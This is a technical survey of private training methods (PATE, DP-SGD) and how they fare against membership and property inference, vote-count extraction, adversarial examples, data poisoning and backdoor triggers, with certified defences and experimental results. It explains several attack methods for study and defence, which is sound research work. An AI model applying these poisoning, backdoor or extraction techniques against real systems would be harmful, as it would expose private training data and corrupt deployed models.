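The two papers also report results for ensembles of 250 teachers on standard digit datasets. Comparable models trained without privacy reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST and 92.8% on SVHN.

| Dataset | Voting rule | Labels released | ε | δ | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2016 rule | 100 | 2.04 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.0% |
| MNIST | 2016 rule | 1,000 | 8.03 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.1% |
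| MNIST | Confident-GNMax | 286 | 1.97 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 2016 rule | 500 | 5.04 | 10⁻⁶ | 82.7% |
| SVHN | 2016 rule | 1,000 | 8.19 | 10⁻⁶ | 90.7% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax | 3,098 | 4.96 | 10⁻⁶ | 91.6% |

The students were more accurate than the labels they learned from. In the 2016 MNIST experiment, individual teachers were right 83.9% of the time on average and their noisy vote 93.2% of the time, but the student reached 98.0% with only 100 labels. It also learned from thousands of unlabelled digits, which form fairly distinct groups even without labels. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues warn that this may work less well for data such as medical records, where the classes may be less distinct. In their own test on hospital records of diabetes patients, though, a student predicted early readmission with 93.9% accuracy at ε = 1.44, about the same as a model trained without privacy.

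Two features of the experiments make the results look better than they might be in practice. The "public" images came from the test sets of the same benchmarks, so they resembled the private images as closely as possible. The ε values in the table also depend on the teachers' votes, and therefore on the private data, so publishing them exactly could leak information. Papernot, Song and colleagues show how to release a noisy ε instead. This raises the expected value from 2.00 to 2.52 for the MNIST student, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.385, and from 4.96 to 5.45 for the SVHN student. They say they chose some settings with full view of the private data, which makes even these figures somewhat optimistic.

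### PATE compared with DP-SGD

In 2016, PATE reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2.04, while DP-SGD reached 97% at ε = 8. The comparison was uneven because the DP-SGD model started from a weaker design and had no extra unlabelled images. Bao and Bindschaedler cite a later comparison, by Uniyal and others, in which PATE again performed better at equal ε. The difference on MNIST is now small, as Modi and colleagues' DP-SGD models reached 97.4% at ε = 2.

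Splitting the data among teachers noticeably reduces their accuracy on harder tasks. In preliminary tests for the master's thesis *Attacking Differentially Private CNNs Trained with PATE*, Ihrig (2021) divided the CIFAR-10 training images among only ten teachers, and each was right about 52% of the time at best. With so few teachers, adding much noise to hide one vote is also likely to change the winning label. DP-SGD, which trains one model on all the data, has reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without public images.

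In a comparison of models that generate synthetic data, PATE often balanced privacy and usefulness better than DP-SGD when the researchers could partition the sensitive data effectively. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, cites this comparison.

Later research has changed most parts of PATE. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes variants that give people different values of ε. One copies the records of people who accept a larger ε to several teachers, and another gives more weight to the votes of teachers trained on such records. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* tested a family of noise shapes for the vote and found that bell-curve noise was nearly the best at returning the true winner.

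The largest change removes the need for public data. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) works with tables of records and uses a pretrained model that predicts a new row's label from labelled example rows in its input, with no further training. Each teacher is the same model with a different shard of the private rows as its examples. The teachers vote on labels for made-up rows, which a program draws at random from the permitted range of each column, and these labelled rows become the student's examples. This works for tables because a random row within the permitted ranges is often useful to label, whereas a random grid of pixels is just static.

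The researchers tested the method on five small datasets, with 748 to 5,404 rows each. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class. Blind guessing scores 50% on this measure.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| PATE vote on real unlabelled rows | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| TabPATE, vote on made-up rows | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| No privacy | 76.7% | 76.7% |

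DP-SGD learned almost nothing here, but its network learned each task from scratch while the teachers used a pretrained model, so the gap doesn't reflect the privacy methods alone. The comparison between real and made-up rows is fairer. Real rows helped at ε = 1, when the teachers could answer few queries well, but made-up rows did slightly better at ε = 10. When the task was to predict numbers instead of classes, made-up rows did worse on all eight datasets. Their average error was 0.81, or 0.76 if the method used part of its ε for noisy statistics about the columns, compared with 0.61 for real rows and 0.41 without privacy.

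### Conditions for the guarantee

PATE's proof does not cover the teachers. They train without noise on small shards, so they memorize a lot. Ihrig's SVHN teachers were right on 99.4% of their own training images but only 85.8% of new ones, a gap that anyone who obtained a teacher could exploit through membership inference. The exact vote counts must also stay secret, because the proof covers only the label that wins after noise is added.

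The ensemble can answer only a limited number of queries, because each answer adds to ε. If it serves users directly, it must stop answering once the total reaches the agreed limit. A student model trained on the ensemble's labels can answer any number of queries, because post-processing does not raise ε above the total from producing those labels.

But a strict limit leaves few labels to learn from. At ε = 1, Ihrig's SVHN ensemble released only 148 labels, and a student trained on them reached 62.4% accuracy. At ε = 5, it released 3,206 labels, and accuracy rose to 87.6%. These students were less accurate than those in the 2018 paper partly because they did not learn from unlabelled images.

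Finally, PATE needs unlabelled inputs. Like the public images used to pretrain DP-SGD models, these must resemble the private data, and the guarantee does not protect them. TabPATE removes the need to supply such inputs for tables, but generating useful images or texts without looking at private ones is much harder.

### What an attacker can still learn

Experiments agree with the theory on what the guarantee covers. Wahdany and colleagues ran the LiRA membership attack on a set of credit records. Without privacy protection, the attack identified 10.9% of the training members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With TabPATE, it did little better than guessing, even at ε = 10. Ihrig found that simple membership attacks were less effective on PATE students than on ordinary models for two of three image datasets. On the third, the attacks failed even without PATE.

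The guarantee does not hide facts about the private data as a whole. In property inference, also called distribution inference, an attacker tries to learn such a fact, for example the share of women in a training set. If half of the private photographs have high contrast, about half of those in every large shard will too, and changing one record makes almost no difference to that proportion. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) gives the same reason why differential privacy fails as a defence against this attack.

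Ihrig tested this on PATE. In some of the private SVHN datasets, half of the images of one digit had enhanced contrast. The attack compared each student's predictions with those of two sets of models, one trained on data with the altered images and one on data without them. It then guessed whether the student's private dataset contained altered images, based on which set was closer. It was right for 19 of 20 students, with ε between 1 and 10. The experiment shows that the students retained a trace of the altered contrast, but it does not show that an outsider could find it, because both sets of comparison models were trained on versions of the private data, which a real attacker would not have. Ihrig also cautions that the number of runs was small.

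Published work on other models supports the general conclusion. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) found that adding noise during training, including differentially private training, did little to stop such attacks, though it also notes that the leakage is often very small. When the property to hide was known, resampling the training data was a better defence in most cases. *QuanText* (2026) also describes differential privacy as weak protection for statistics about a whole dataset.

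An ensemble that answers users directly can also leak information about the people whose data users submit as queries. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker sends the same input many times and records how often each label comes back. Because the noise level is public, the attacker can calculate how often each label would appear for any split of the votes, then search for the split that best fits the recorded answers.

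In the 180–70 vote, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 40 and no agreement check, 10,000 queries return the minority label about 260 times. That rate implies a lead of about 110 votes, so an attacker who knows there are 250 teachers can work out the split to within a vote or two. Less noise would make the attack harder. At a standard deviation of 20, the minority label appears about once in 20,000 queries, too rarely to measure. With no noise, the attacker would learn only which class won.

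Wang, Schuster and colleagues simulated the attack on 30 sets of vote counts from the 2016 experiments, keeping ε within 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the attacker assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong class on MNIST and 5% on SVHN. In tests with 10,000 queries, adding more noise generally reduced the attacker's errors and often the privacy loss.

Vote counts can reveal private facts because teachers tend to disagree about unusual people. The researchers trained 250 teacher models to predict income from census records with the education columns removed. They guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people they flagged had one. But only about 1% of people in the full dataset have a PhD. At that rate, about 3% of those flagged would have one, which is better than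 chance but means that most of the guesses would be wrong.

None of this breaks the differential privacy guarantee, which covers the teachers' training records and not the person in the query. It also doesn't affect a developer who releases only a student, because outsiders then cannot send the same query to the teachers repeatedly. An ensemble that serves users directly could store its first answer to each query and repeat it, but an attacker could get around this by altering the input slightly each time.

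## Why a guarantee about datasets says nothing about altered inputs

The guarantees of DP-SGD and PATE concern changes to training records. An adversarial example is an input altered after training, and differential privacy does not compare a model's outputs on two inputs.

### The two definitions side by side

Differential privacy limits how far Pr[M(D) ∈ S] can exceed Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], where M is the training algorithm, D and D′ are neighbouring datasets and S is any set of models. Robustness concerns a single trained model f. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call f robust on an input x, for changes up to size r, if

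f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

| | Differential privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One training record | The input, by up to r |
| What stays fixed | The set S of models, for example those that misclassify a given image | The trained model |
| What must hold steady | The probability that training produces a model in S | The predicted class |
| Where chance comes in | During training | Nowhere, for an ordinary model |

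Let Wrong(x) be the set of models that misclassify x. Differential privacy limits how much the chance of getting a model in Wrong(x′) can differ between training on D and training on D′. With the dataset fixed, an adversarial example exists when the trained model lies outside Wrong(x) but inside Wrong(x′). The privacy inequality has the same set on both sides, so it does not relate Wrong(x) to Wrong(x′) and cannot rule this out.

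Differential privacy and adversarial robustness can share a general definition, but an algorithm can satisfy it for datasets and fail it for images. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) shows that general forms of the two definitions are "strictly equivalent". The proof does not specify what kind of input the algorithm takes. The shared definition describes privacy when the inputs are datasets that differ in one record, and robustness when they are images that differ by a small change to the pixels. Lecuyer and colleagues, who built a defence on the image version, note that private training does not necessarily produce a robust model, and that their own training method does not protect the training data.

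### Private training preserves weaknesses too

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the probability that a given altered input fools the model, but this is little help to a defender because the probability itself can be high. Fix an altered image x′ and take S to be Wrong(x′). Suppose that training on D has a 90% chance of producing a model that x′ fools, with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ. If one record changes, the definition keeps that probability between 88.9% and 91.0%. A probability of 0.1% would also barely change.

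The argument also covers an attacker who designs the altered input after inspecting the model. Let S be the set of all models that misclassify at least one image within distance r of x. S is still fixed, so the same inequality applies. Averaged over a test set, the inequality limits how much one record can change the expected robust accuracy, but it sets no minimum for that accuracy.

Even this stability is not guaranteed when ε is large. At ε = 8, the definition allows the 90% to drop to 0.03% after one record changes, though nothing suggests that real training behaves this way.

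### Constructions that separate privacy from robustness

Simple examples prove that neither property implies the other. For instance, an algorithm could ignore its training data and always return the same linear classifier. This classifier multiplies each of a digit image's 784 pixels by a fixed weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results to get a score. It chooses one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Every dataset produces the same classifier, so ε and δ are both zero, the strictest possible privacy guarantee.

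Now suppose an image scores 7.84. An attacker darkens every pixel with weight +1 by r and brightens every pixel with weight −1 by r, which lowers the score by 784r. The score reaches zero at r = 0.01 and changes sign just beyond it, provided no pixel is too close to black or white to move that far. Changes of 0.01 in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.28. The attack moves the score 28 times as far because all 784 changes push it the same way.

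The argument does not depend on this classifier being useless. An engineer could train an accurate network on public photographs without using the private records. ε would again be zero for those records, and the network would still have whatever weaknesses ordinary training gave it.

An engineer can also make an existing private model fragile without changing its ε. For example, they could wrap a digit classifier trained with DP-SGD in a few lines of code that change its answer to a different class if all 28 pixels in the image's top row have a brightness of exactly 1/255. The code does not use the private data, so the guarantee still holds by post-processing. The margins of MNIST digits are normally black, so accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changes. But an attacker can now cause a mistake on almost any digit by brightening the top row by 1/255, which nobody would notice.

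The engineer can also use post-processing to add a real defence, such as averaging the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. Both versions have the same ε, although one is fragile and the other may be robust.

Robustness is also possible without privacy. Suppose a developer releases a classifier that assigns every input the same class, along with a copy of the training set. No change to an input alters the prediction, so the classifier is robust for every r. But the release contains D with probability 1 if D was the training set, and with probability 0 if D′ was. It therefore satisfies differential privacy only for δ = 1, which provides no protection.

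A classifier could ignore its input and always return the most common label in its training set, with ties going to class B. If 51 records have label A and 50 have label B, it always returns A, but removing one A record makes it always return B. An observer who knows the other 100 records can therefore tell from a single prediction whether that record was present, even though the classifier is perfectly robust.

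These examples rule out any general formula that converts ε into a guaranteed r, or the reverse. They do not show that DP-SGD usually makes models fragile, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### The timing of the noise in DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds a lot of noise to the gradients during training, but this noise does not confuse an attacker at prediction time. When training ends, the noise's effects are part of the parameters, and the model returns the same output each time it receives the same input. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, as for any other network, and follow it to an adversarial example.

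*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) studies an attacker who tampers with training data. This attacker knows the dataset, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but must act before the algorithm draws the noise. Someone who alters an input acts after the draw and can therefore adapt the attack to the trained model. Ma and colleagues point out that their defence needs randomness only in learning, while earlier defences against altered inputs, also based on differential privacy, need it in prediction.

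Retraining the model with fresh noise for every query would not provide the missing guarantee either. The attacker could no longer study the exact model in use, but differential privacy would still not limit how much the average prediction could differ between x and x′. The algorithm that ignores its data, for example, returns the same fragile classifier every time it is retrained.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether a defence acts during training or at prediction time. The paper tests model inversion, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an image according to a face classifier's answers until it represents one of the classes. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against the unprotected classifier. Adding noise to inputs at prediction time and taking a majority vote lowered this to 21%, with 98.4% accuracy. DP-SGD, which acts during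 training, had to reduce accuracy to 61.7% to bring the attack's success rate down to a comparable level. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to DP-SGD limiting what a model memorizes about a record, while this attack exploits how predictions respond to the input. The experiment concerns privacy and not misclassification, but adversarial examples also exploit a model's response to small input changes.

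### One altered input reaches every PATE teacher

PATE's guarantee does not cover altered inputs, though its use of a vote makes it seem a more promising defence. The proof relies on each private record reaching only one teacher, but an input goes to all of them. An attacker who alters an input may therefore change any number of votes, up to all 250 in the earlier example of a 180–70 vote.

In the extreme case where every teacher is a linear classifier with the same ±1 weights, a change that fools one fools them all. Real teachers differ more, but they learn the same task from similar data, and PATE's proof does not limit how many of them a single altered input can fool.

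The noise added to the vote does not correct the answer when most teachers are wrong. Suppose an altered image reverses the 180–70 vote. Under the 2016 rule with γ = 0.05, the ensemble then returns the attacker's class 99.23% of the time, the same rate at which it returned the correct class before. Confident-GNMax has the same weakness, because a large wrong majority passes its agreement check as easily as a large correct one. The privacy accountant also calculates the same small privacy loss for both, since it measures only how much the answer depends on one teacher.

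In the usual setup, the developer releases only the student, so users have no access to the teachers' vote. Abadi and colleagues note that the developer can even discard the teachers once the student is ready. The student is a single network that predicts without voting or added noise, so a white-box attacker can compute its gradients as for any other network.

The student's training does not guarantee stable predictions on altered inputs either. The MNIST student trained with Confident-GNMax learned from 286 labels on ordinary digits. Those labels indicate the right class at 286 points, but they do not limit how the student's predictions change a short distance away.

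### Poisoned training data

Differential privacy does offer some protection against data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data instead of the model's inputs. The poisoned dataset differs from the clean one in k records, so group privacy applies. If δ = 0, the poisoned records can multiply the probability of any given failure by at most e^(kε).

Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for any "attack cost", a number the attacker wants to make small, such as the squared distance between the model's parameters and a set the attacker prefers. If the cost cannot be negative and δ = 0, changing k records cannot reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times its expected value on clean data. To reduce it by a factor of 100, an attacker must therefore change at least 47 records at ε = 0.1 and at least 5 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the theorem does not rule out that one record is enough.

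The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows. If a certain failure happens in one clean training run in a million, ten poisoned records at ε = 1 can raise its probability by a factor of up to about 22,000, to at most 2.2%. If it happens in one run in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability.

A positive δ weakens the bound further. Over k records it adds

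δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

to the probability. For ten records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this term alone is 0.13.

Ma and colleagues tested attacks on two older private training methods, one that adds noise to the function that training minimizes and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough records, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the attacks were too weak or the bound is too loose.

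PATE's protection against poisoning is also incomplete, because it limits the influence of the private records but not of the public inputs the student learns from. An attacker who tampers with those inputs can therefore influence the student in ways that ε does not bound.

### Certificates from partitioning and voting

Voting can give a much stronger guarantee against poisoning if the vote remains in use at prediction time. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, resembles PATE without the noise and the student:

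1. A hash function, which computes a number from the contents of a record, assigns each training record to one of m partitions.
2. An engineer trains one classifier on each partition.
3. For each new input, all m classifiers vote and the class with the most votes wins.

The hash depends only on the record, so adding or deleting a record does not move any other record to a different partition. The training procedure sorts the records and fixes its random seeds, so the same partition always produces the same classifier. Adding or deleting a record can therefore affect only one vote.

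A changed vote can take one away from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is therefore certain to survive

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. A 180–70 vote survives 55 changes, or 54 if ties go to the runner-up. Replacing a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the prediction survives 27 replacements in either case.

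This certificate is deterministic, unlike the bound from group privacy. Levine and Feizi computed it for every test image in three datasets, including one of German traffic signs. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Partitions | Average images per partition | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
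|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of partitions, so large certificates require many classifiers. But more partitions leave less data to train each classifier. On MNIST, a vote among classifiers that are individually right only half the time is still 93.4% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighs the extra votes, and the median certificate falls from 9 to 5.

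If the attacker can change only labels, a variant does far better. It learns visual features from all the images without their labels, then trains each classifier on the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, it reached 89.0% accuracy, and its predictions on at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

General defences against data poisoning may have little room for improvement. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. Splitting the data into about N/n partitions comes close to that limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the method's classifiers use the most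 data-efficient learner.

Each of these certificates applies to one fixed input, so the certificate for the original image does not apply to an altered one. An attacker who alters the input can affect all m classifiers at once, just as with PATE's teachers.

### Backdoors, which alter both the data and the input

A backdoor attack combines poisoning with an altered input. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns the attacker's label to inputs that contain the trigger.

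Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether differential privacy prevents this. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested DP-SGD and PATE on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel trigger on half the training images of one class and relabelled them as another. Without a defence, the trigger worked on 100% of MNIST test images from the chosen class and 98.1% of those from CIFAR-10. More noise in DP-SGD reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. PATE was also effective against the attack, which Razmi and colleagues attribute to its separately trained teachers. Settings other than the noise, such as the agreement threshold, also strongly affected the results.

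Group privacy cannot explain these results, because at ε = 1 its bound for 2,500 images, half a CIFAR-10 class, is a factor of e^2500. The protection must come from how the methods treat these poisoned images, and a different attack might avoid it. Razmi and colleagues also found that well-tuned algorithms with a weaker guarantee, which keeps only the labels private, could defend better than DP-SGD or PATE.

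Certificates from partitioning can cover backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this holds only if the trigger fails against a model trained without poisoned data. A few poisoned records cannot change the prediction if the clean ensemble classifies the image with the trigger correctly and by a wide margin. But when the trigger is itself an adversarial example, the clean ensemble already misclassifies the image, and the certificate can only guarantee that poisoning won't change that wrong prediction.

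In May 2026, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* removed this condition by certifying both changes together. Its definition requires the prediction to stay the same for every dataset with up to k changed records and every input within distance r of the original. In each of many trials, the method draws a model at random and adds Gaussian noise to the input. It then outputs the most common prediction across the trials.

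One way to draw the model is to pick one of the m classifiers from Deep Partition Aggregation. Let δ_input(ε) be the smallest δ for which the input noise hides a change of size r at a given ε. For both changes together, the paper proves that

δ_joint(ε) = k/m + (1 − k/m) · δ_input(ε)

The k changed records can affect at most k of the m partitions. The method picks one of these partitions with probability at most k/m, and in that case the proof assumes the worst possible outcome. Otherwise the training data for that trial is unchanged, and the input noise only has to mask the change to the input.

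For example, suppose there are 100 partitions, the input noise has standard deviation 0.25 per pixel, and the winning class gets 95% of the trials. With no poisoned records, the theorem certifies the prediction against any change to the input of L2 length below 0.41. This limit falls to 0.36 with ten poisoned records and 0.10 with 40. With 45, the theorem gives no guarantee against input changes.

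The formula also shows that the protection against altered inputs comes entirely from the input noise. Without that noise, δ_input is 1 for any altered input, so δ_joint is 1 regardless of the number of partitions.

The method uses the mathematics of differential privacy but doesn't give the training records useful privacy. When one record changes and the input stays the same, picking one of 100 partitions satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. A δ that large permits serious exposure, as it does in the algorithm that publishes one random record in full.

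DP-SGD can replace the partitions. The proof then has a separate case for each possible mix of added and removed records, k + 1 in all, which gives a tighter result than a single worst case. The paper also corrects an error in a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD by Liu, Cullen and others. Their analysis assumed that the sum of clipped gradients could move by at most C however many records changed, but k records can move it by kC. With ten changed records, a noise multiplier of 3 therefore protects only as well as 0.3 would against a single contribution of length C, so the earlier certificates overstated the protection.

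The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Certifying DP-SGD this way is slow because it requires training many models on the same data. Releasing those models or their predictions also adds to the total ε. The certificate applies to the vote among the models on noisy inputs. A developer who releases only one of them and runs it on inputs without noise gets DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for that model but no certificate for its predictions.

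## Attack experiments on privately trained models

Since neither privacy nor robustness implies the other, only experiments can show how DP-SGD models usually perform under attack. Researchers train one network with DP-SGD and a similar one with ordinary gradient descent, attack both in the same way, and compare their robust accuracy, the share of test inputs each still classifies correctly. Private models usually have lower accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), so they can score worse under attack without being any easier to fool.

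### The first tests on MNIST

Tursynbek and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, on MNIST. The private version used a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clipping norm of 1, which gave an ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Clean accuracy was 99.1% with ordinary training and 96.5% with DP-SGD, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Forty steps of PGD with an L-infinity limit of r = 0.1 lowered these accuracies to 80.4% and 60.9%, widening the gap to 19.6 points.

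The difference in clean accuracy explains little of this. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, PGD fooled the ordinary network on about 19% and the private one on 37%. At r = 0.3 the gap almost vanished, but only because the attack reduced both networks' accuracy to 1% or less.

Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each image lies from the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. For each wrong class k, they divided the correct class's lead by the rate at which a change to the input can reduce it:

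distance to class k ≈ (f_true(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇ₓf_true(x) − ∇ₓf_k(x)‖

Here f_k(x) is the network's score for class k, and the estimate is the smallest result over all wrong classes. The norm in the denominator is L2 for an L2 distance and L1, the sum of absolute values, for an L-infinity distance. With DP-SGD, the average L2 distance fell from 1.97 to 1.65 and the average L-infinity distance from 0.154 to 0.131. The formula treats the scores as linear functions of the input, so it is less reliable where they curve. On 100 test images, the largest curvature of the private network's loss was about 100 times that of the ordinary network's.

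The private network was also less accurate overall on images with corruption that was not adversarial. MNIST-C is a version of the MNIST test set with 31 common kinds of image corruption. Average accuracy on it was 90.7% for the ordinary network and 74.7% for the private one, but the gap varied greatly by type of corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.5% |
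| Shot noise (graininess) | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| Rotation | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| Frost | 94.1% | 30.6% |
| Fog | 91.6% | 27.0% |
| Brightness | 96.7% | 27.6% |

Frost, fog and brightness all lighten the digits' normally black background. The private network may depend on a dark background, though the experiment did not test this directly.

On CIFAR-10, the private network reached 70.1% clean accuracy and the ordinary one 81.3%. Tursynbek and colleagues judged this gap too large for a comparison under attack to be informative, so they compared only distances and curvature. The decision boundaries were about 11% closer with DP-SGD. (The paper's averages for CIFAR-10 appear to have their norms swapped, since the L-infinity distances are larger than the L2 distances, which is impossible.)

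### More attacks and a wider range of settings

Boenisch and colleagues again used MNIST, with two networks, an adapted LeNet and one of their own design, and tried noise multipliers up to 3 and clipping norms up to 10. They attacked each model on 1,000 test images that it had classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not affect the comparison.

The table gives two measures of robustness. The Carlini-Wagner figure is the L2 perturbation the attack needed to reach a 100% success rate, so a lower figure means a less robust model. The boundary attack figure is the share of images on which the attack fooled the model within an L2 distance of 1.

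| Training | LeNet: Carlini-Wagner | LeNet: boundary attack | Custom: Carlini-Wagner | Custom: boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| Clipping at C = 1, no noise | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| Clipping at C = 10, no noise | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| Noise multiplier 3, C = 1 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 1.24 | 26.0% |
| Noise multiplier 1.3, C = 10 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
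| Noise multiplier 3, C = 10 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

At the noisiest setting, the perturbation needed against LeNet fell from 1.21 to 0.15. The changes were much smaller with C = 1. The custom network withstood the Carlini-Wagner attack slightly better than its ordinary counterpart at every noise level, while LeNet did somewhat worse. Also with C = 1, the boundary attack fooled the private custom networks slightly more often than the ordinary one within a distance of 1, but less often within a distance of 2 (65% to 74%, compared with 83%).

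The two settings with a noise multiplier of 3 have the same ε because they differ only in the clipping norm C, but fooling LeNet took a perturbation of 1.01 at C = 1 and only 0.15 at C = 10. Raising C from 1 to 10 makes the noise ten times as large, but the useful part of the update usually grows less, since a gradient already shorter than 1 stays the same length. Boenisch and colleagues also kept the learning rate at 0.05, so the noise added to the parameters at each step grew tenfold too. A lower learning rate might have avoided some of the damage.

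Adversarial examples often transfer: an input designed to fool one network also fools another. In these experiments, examples made against ordinary networks fooled private ones more often than examples made against private networks fooled ordinary ones. Transfer rates between private networks were often higher still. An attacker who can train a substitute model on similar data could therefore prepare an attack without access to the private model's parameters.

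### Gradient masking

Some private models in both studies seemed unusually robust. Tursynbek and colleagues found that with C = 3 or more, accuracy under FGSM levelled off as the attack grew stronger, and did so at a higher value for larger C. They suggested that gradient noise had helped the network learn. Boenisch and colleagues saw a similar plateau with PGD at r = 0.3. More steps eventually brought the attack's success rate to 100% against most models, but against the custom network with C = 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, the rate stopped rising after about ten steps.

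The boundary attack showed that these models were in fact the most fragile. It fooled them on 98.3% and 93.6% of images within an L2 distance of 1. PGD had been allowed much larger changes overall, since shifting every pixel by 0.3 amounts to an L2 distance of 8.4.

PGD failed because of gradient masking, meaning that the models' gradients had become useless to an attacker. Boenisch and colleagues found that gradients inside the networks ranged from about −10 to 10 in the ordinary models and from about −200 to 200 in the private custom models. A larger share of the private models' gradients was also exactly zero, and PGD leaves a pixel unchanged if its gradient is zero.

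Computer arithmetic can produce such zeros. Suppose the correct class scores 200 higher than every other class. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives each wrong class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot represent a number that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, even if a small change to the image would reverse the decision.

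To show that privacy settings alone can cause masking, Boenisch and colleagues looked for combinations that did so while keeping accuracy fairly high. One was a noise multiplier of 2 with C = 5 on the custom network. Measured by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also follows gradients, this private model was slightly more robust than the ordinary network, since fooling it took a perturbation of 1.34 rather than 1.20. But the boundary attack succeeded within a distance of 1 on 95.3% of images for the private model, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network.

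A later survey, Cresswell's *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), misreports this result. It states that DP-SGD raised "MIA success rates" from 19% to 95%, having defined MIA as a membership inference attack. The figures are success rates for adversarial examples, not for identifying training records, which DP-SGD makes harder. The 95% rate is also not typical of private models, because the researchers chose these settings to produce masking. With the same noise multiplier and C = 1, the boundary attack fooled the custom network on 22.6% of images.

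Testers can check for gradient masking by comparing attacks. PGD should do at least as well as the single step of FGSM, and attacks that use gradients should beat those that use only the model's decisions. Examples made against the model itself should fool it more often than examples transferred from a similar one. More steps and a larger r should keep raising the success rate, eventually to 100%. If a model fails any of these checks, its robust accuracy may come from masking rather than real robustness.

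### One value of ε, two very different models

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that the earlier studies had blamed privacy for the effects of poor settings. Their main experiment used SimCLRv2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained a final linear layer on CIFAR-10 using DP-SGD with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

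The experiments compared two ways of choosing the clipping norm and learning rate. The first used values from earlier work that aimed for the highest clean accuracy, and the second searched for values that gave the highest robust accuracy under PGD at r = 2/255, a change of two brightness levels out of 255. None of the models in the table was trained on adversarial examples.

| Training | Settings chosen for | Clean accuracy | r = 2/255 | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
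|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean accuracy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | clean accuracy | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | robustness | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | robustness | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |

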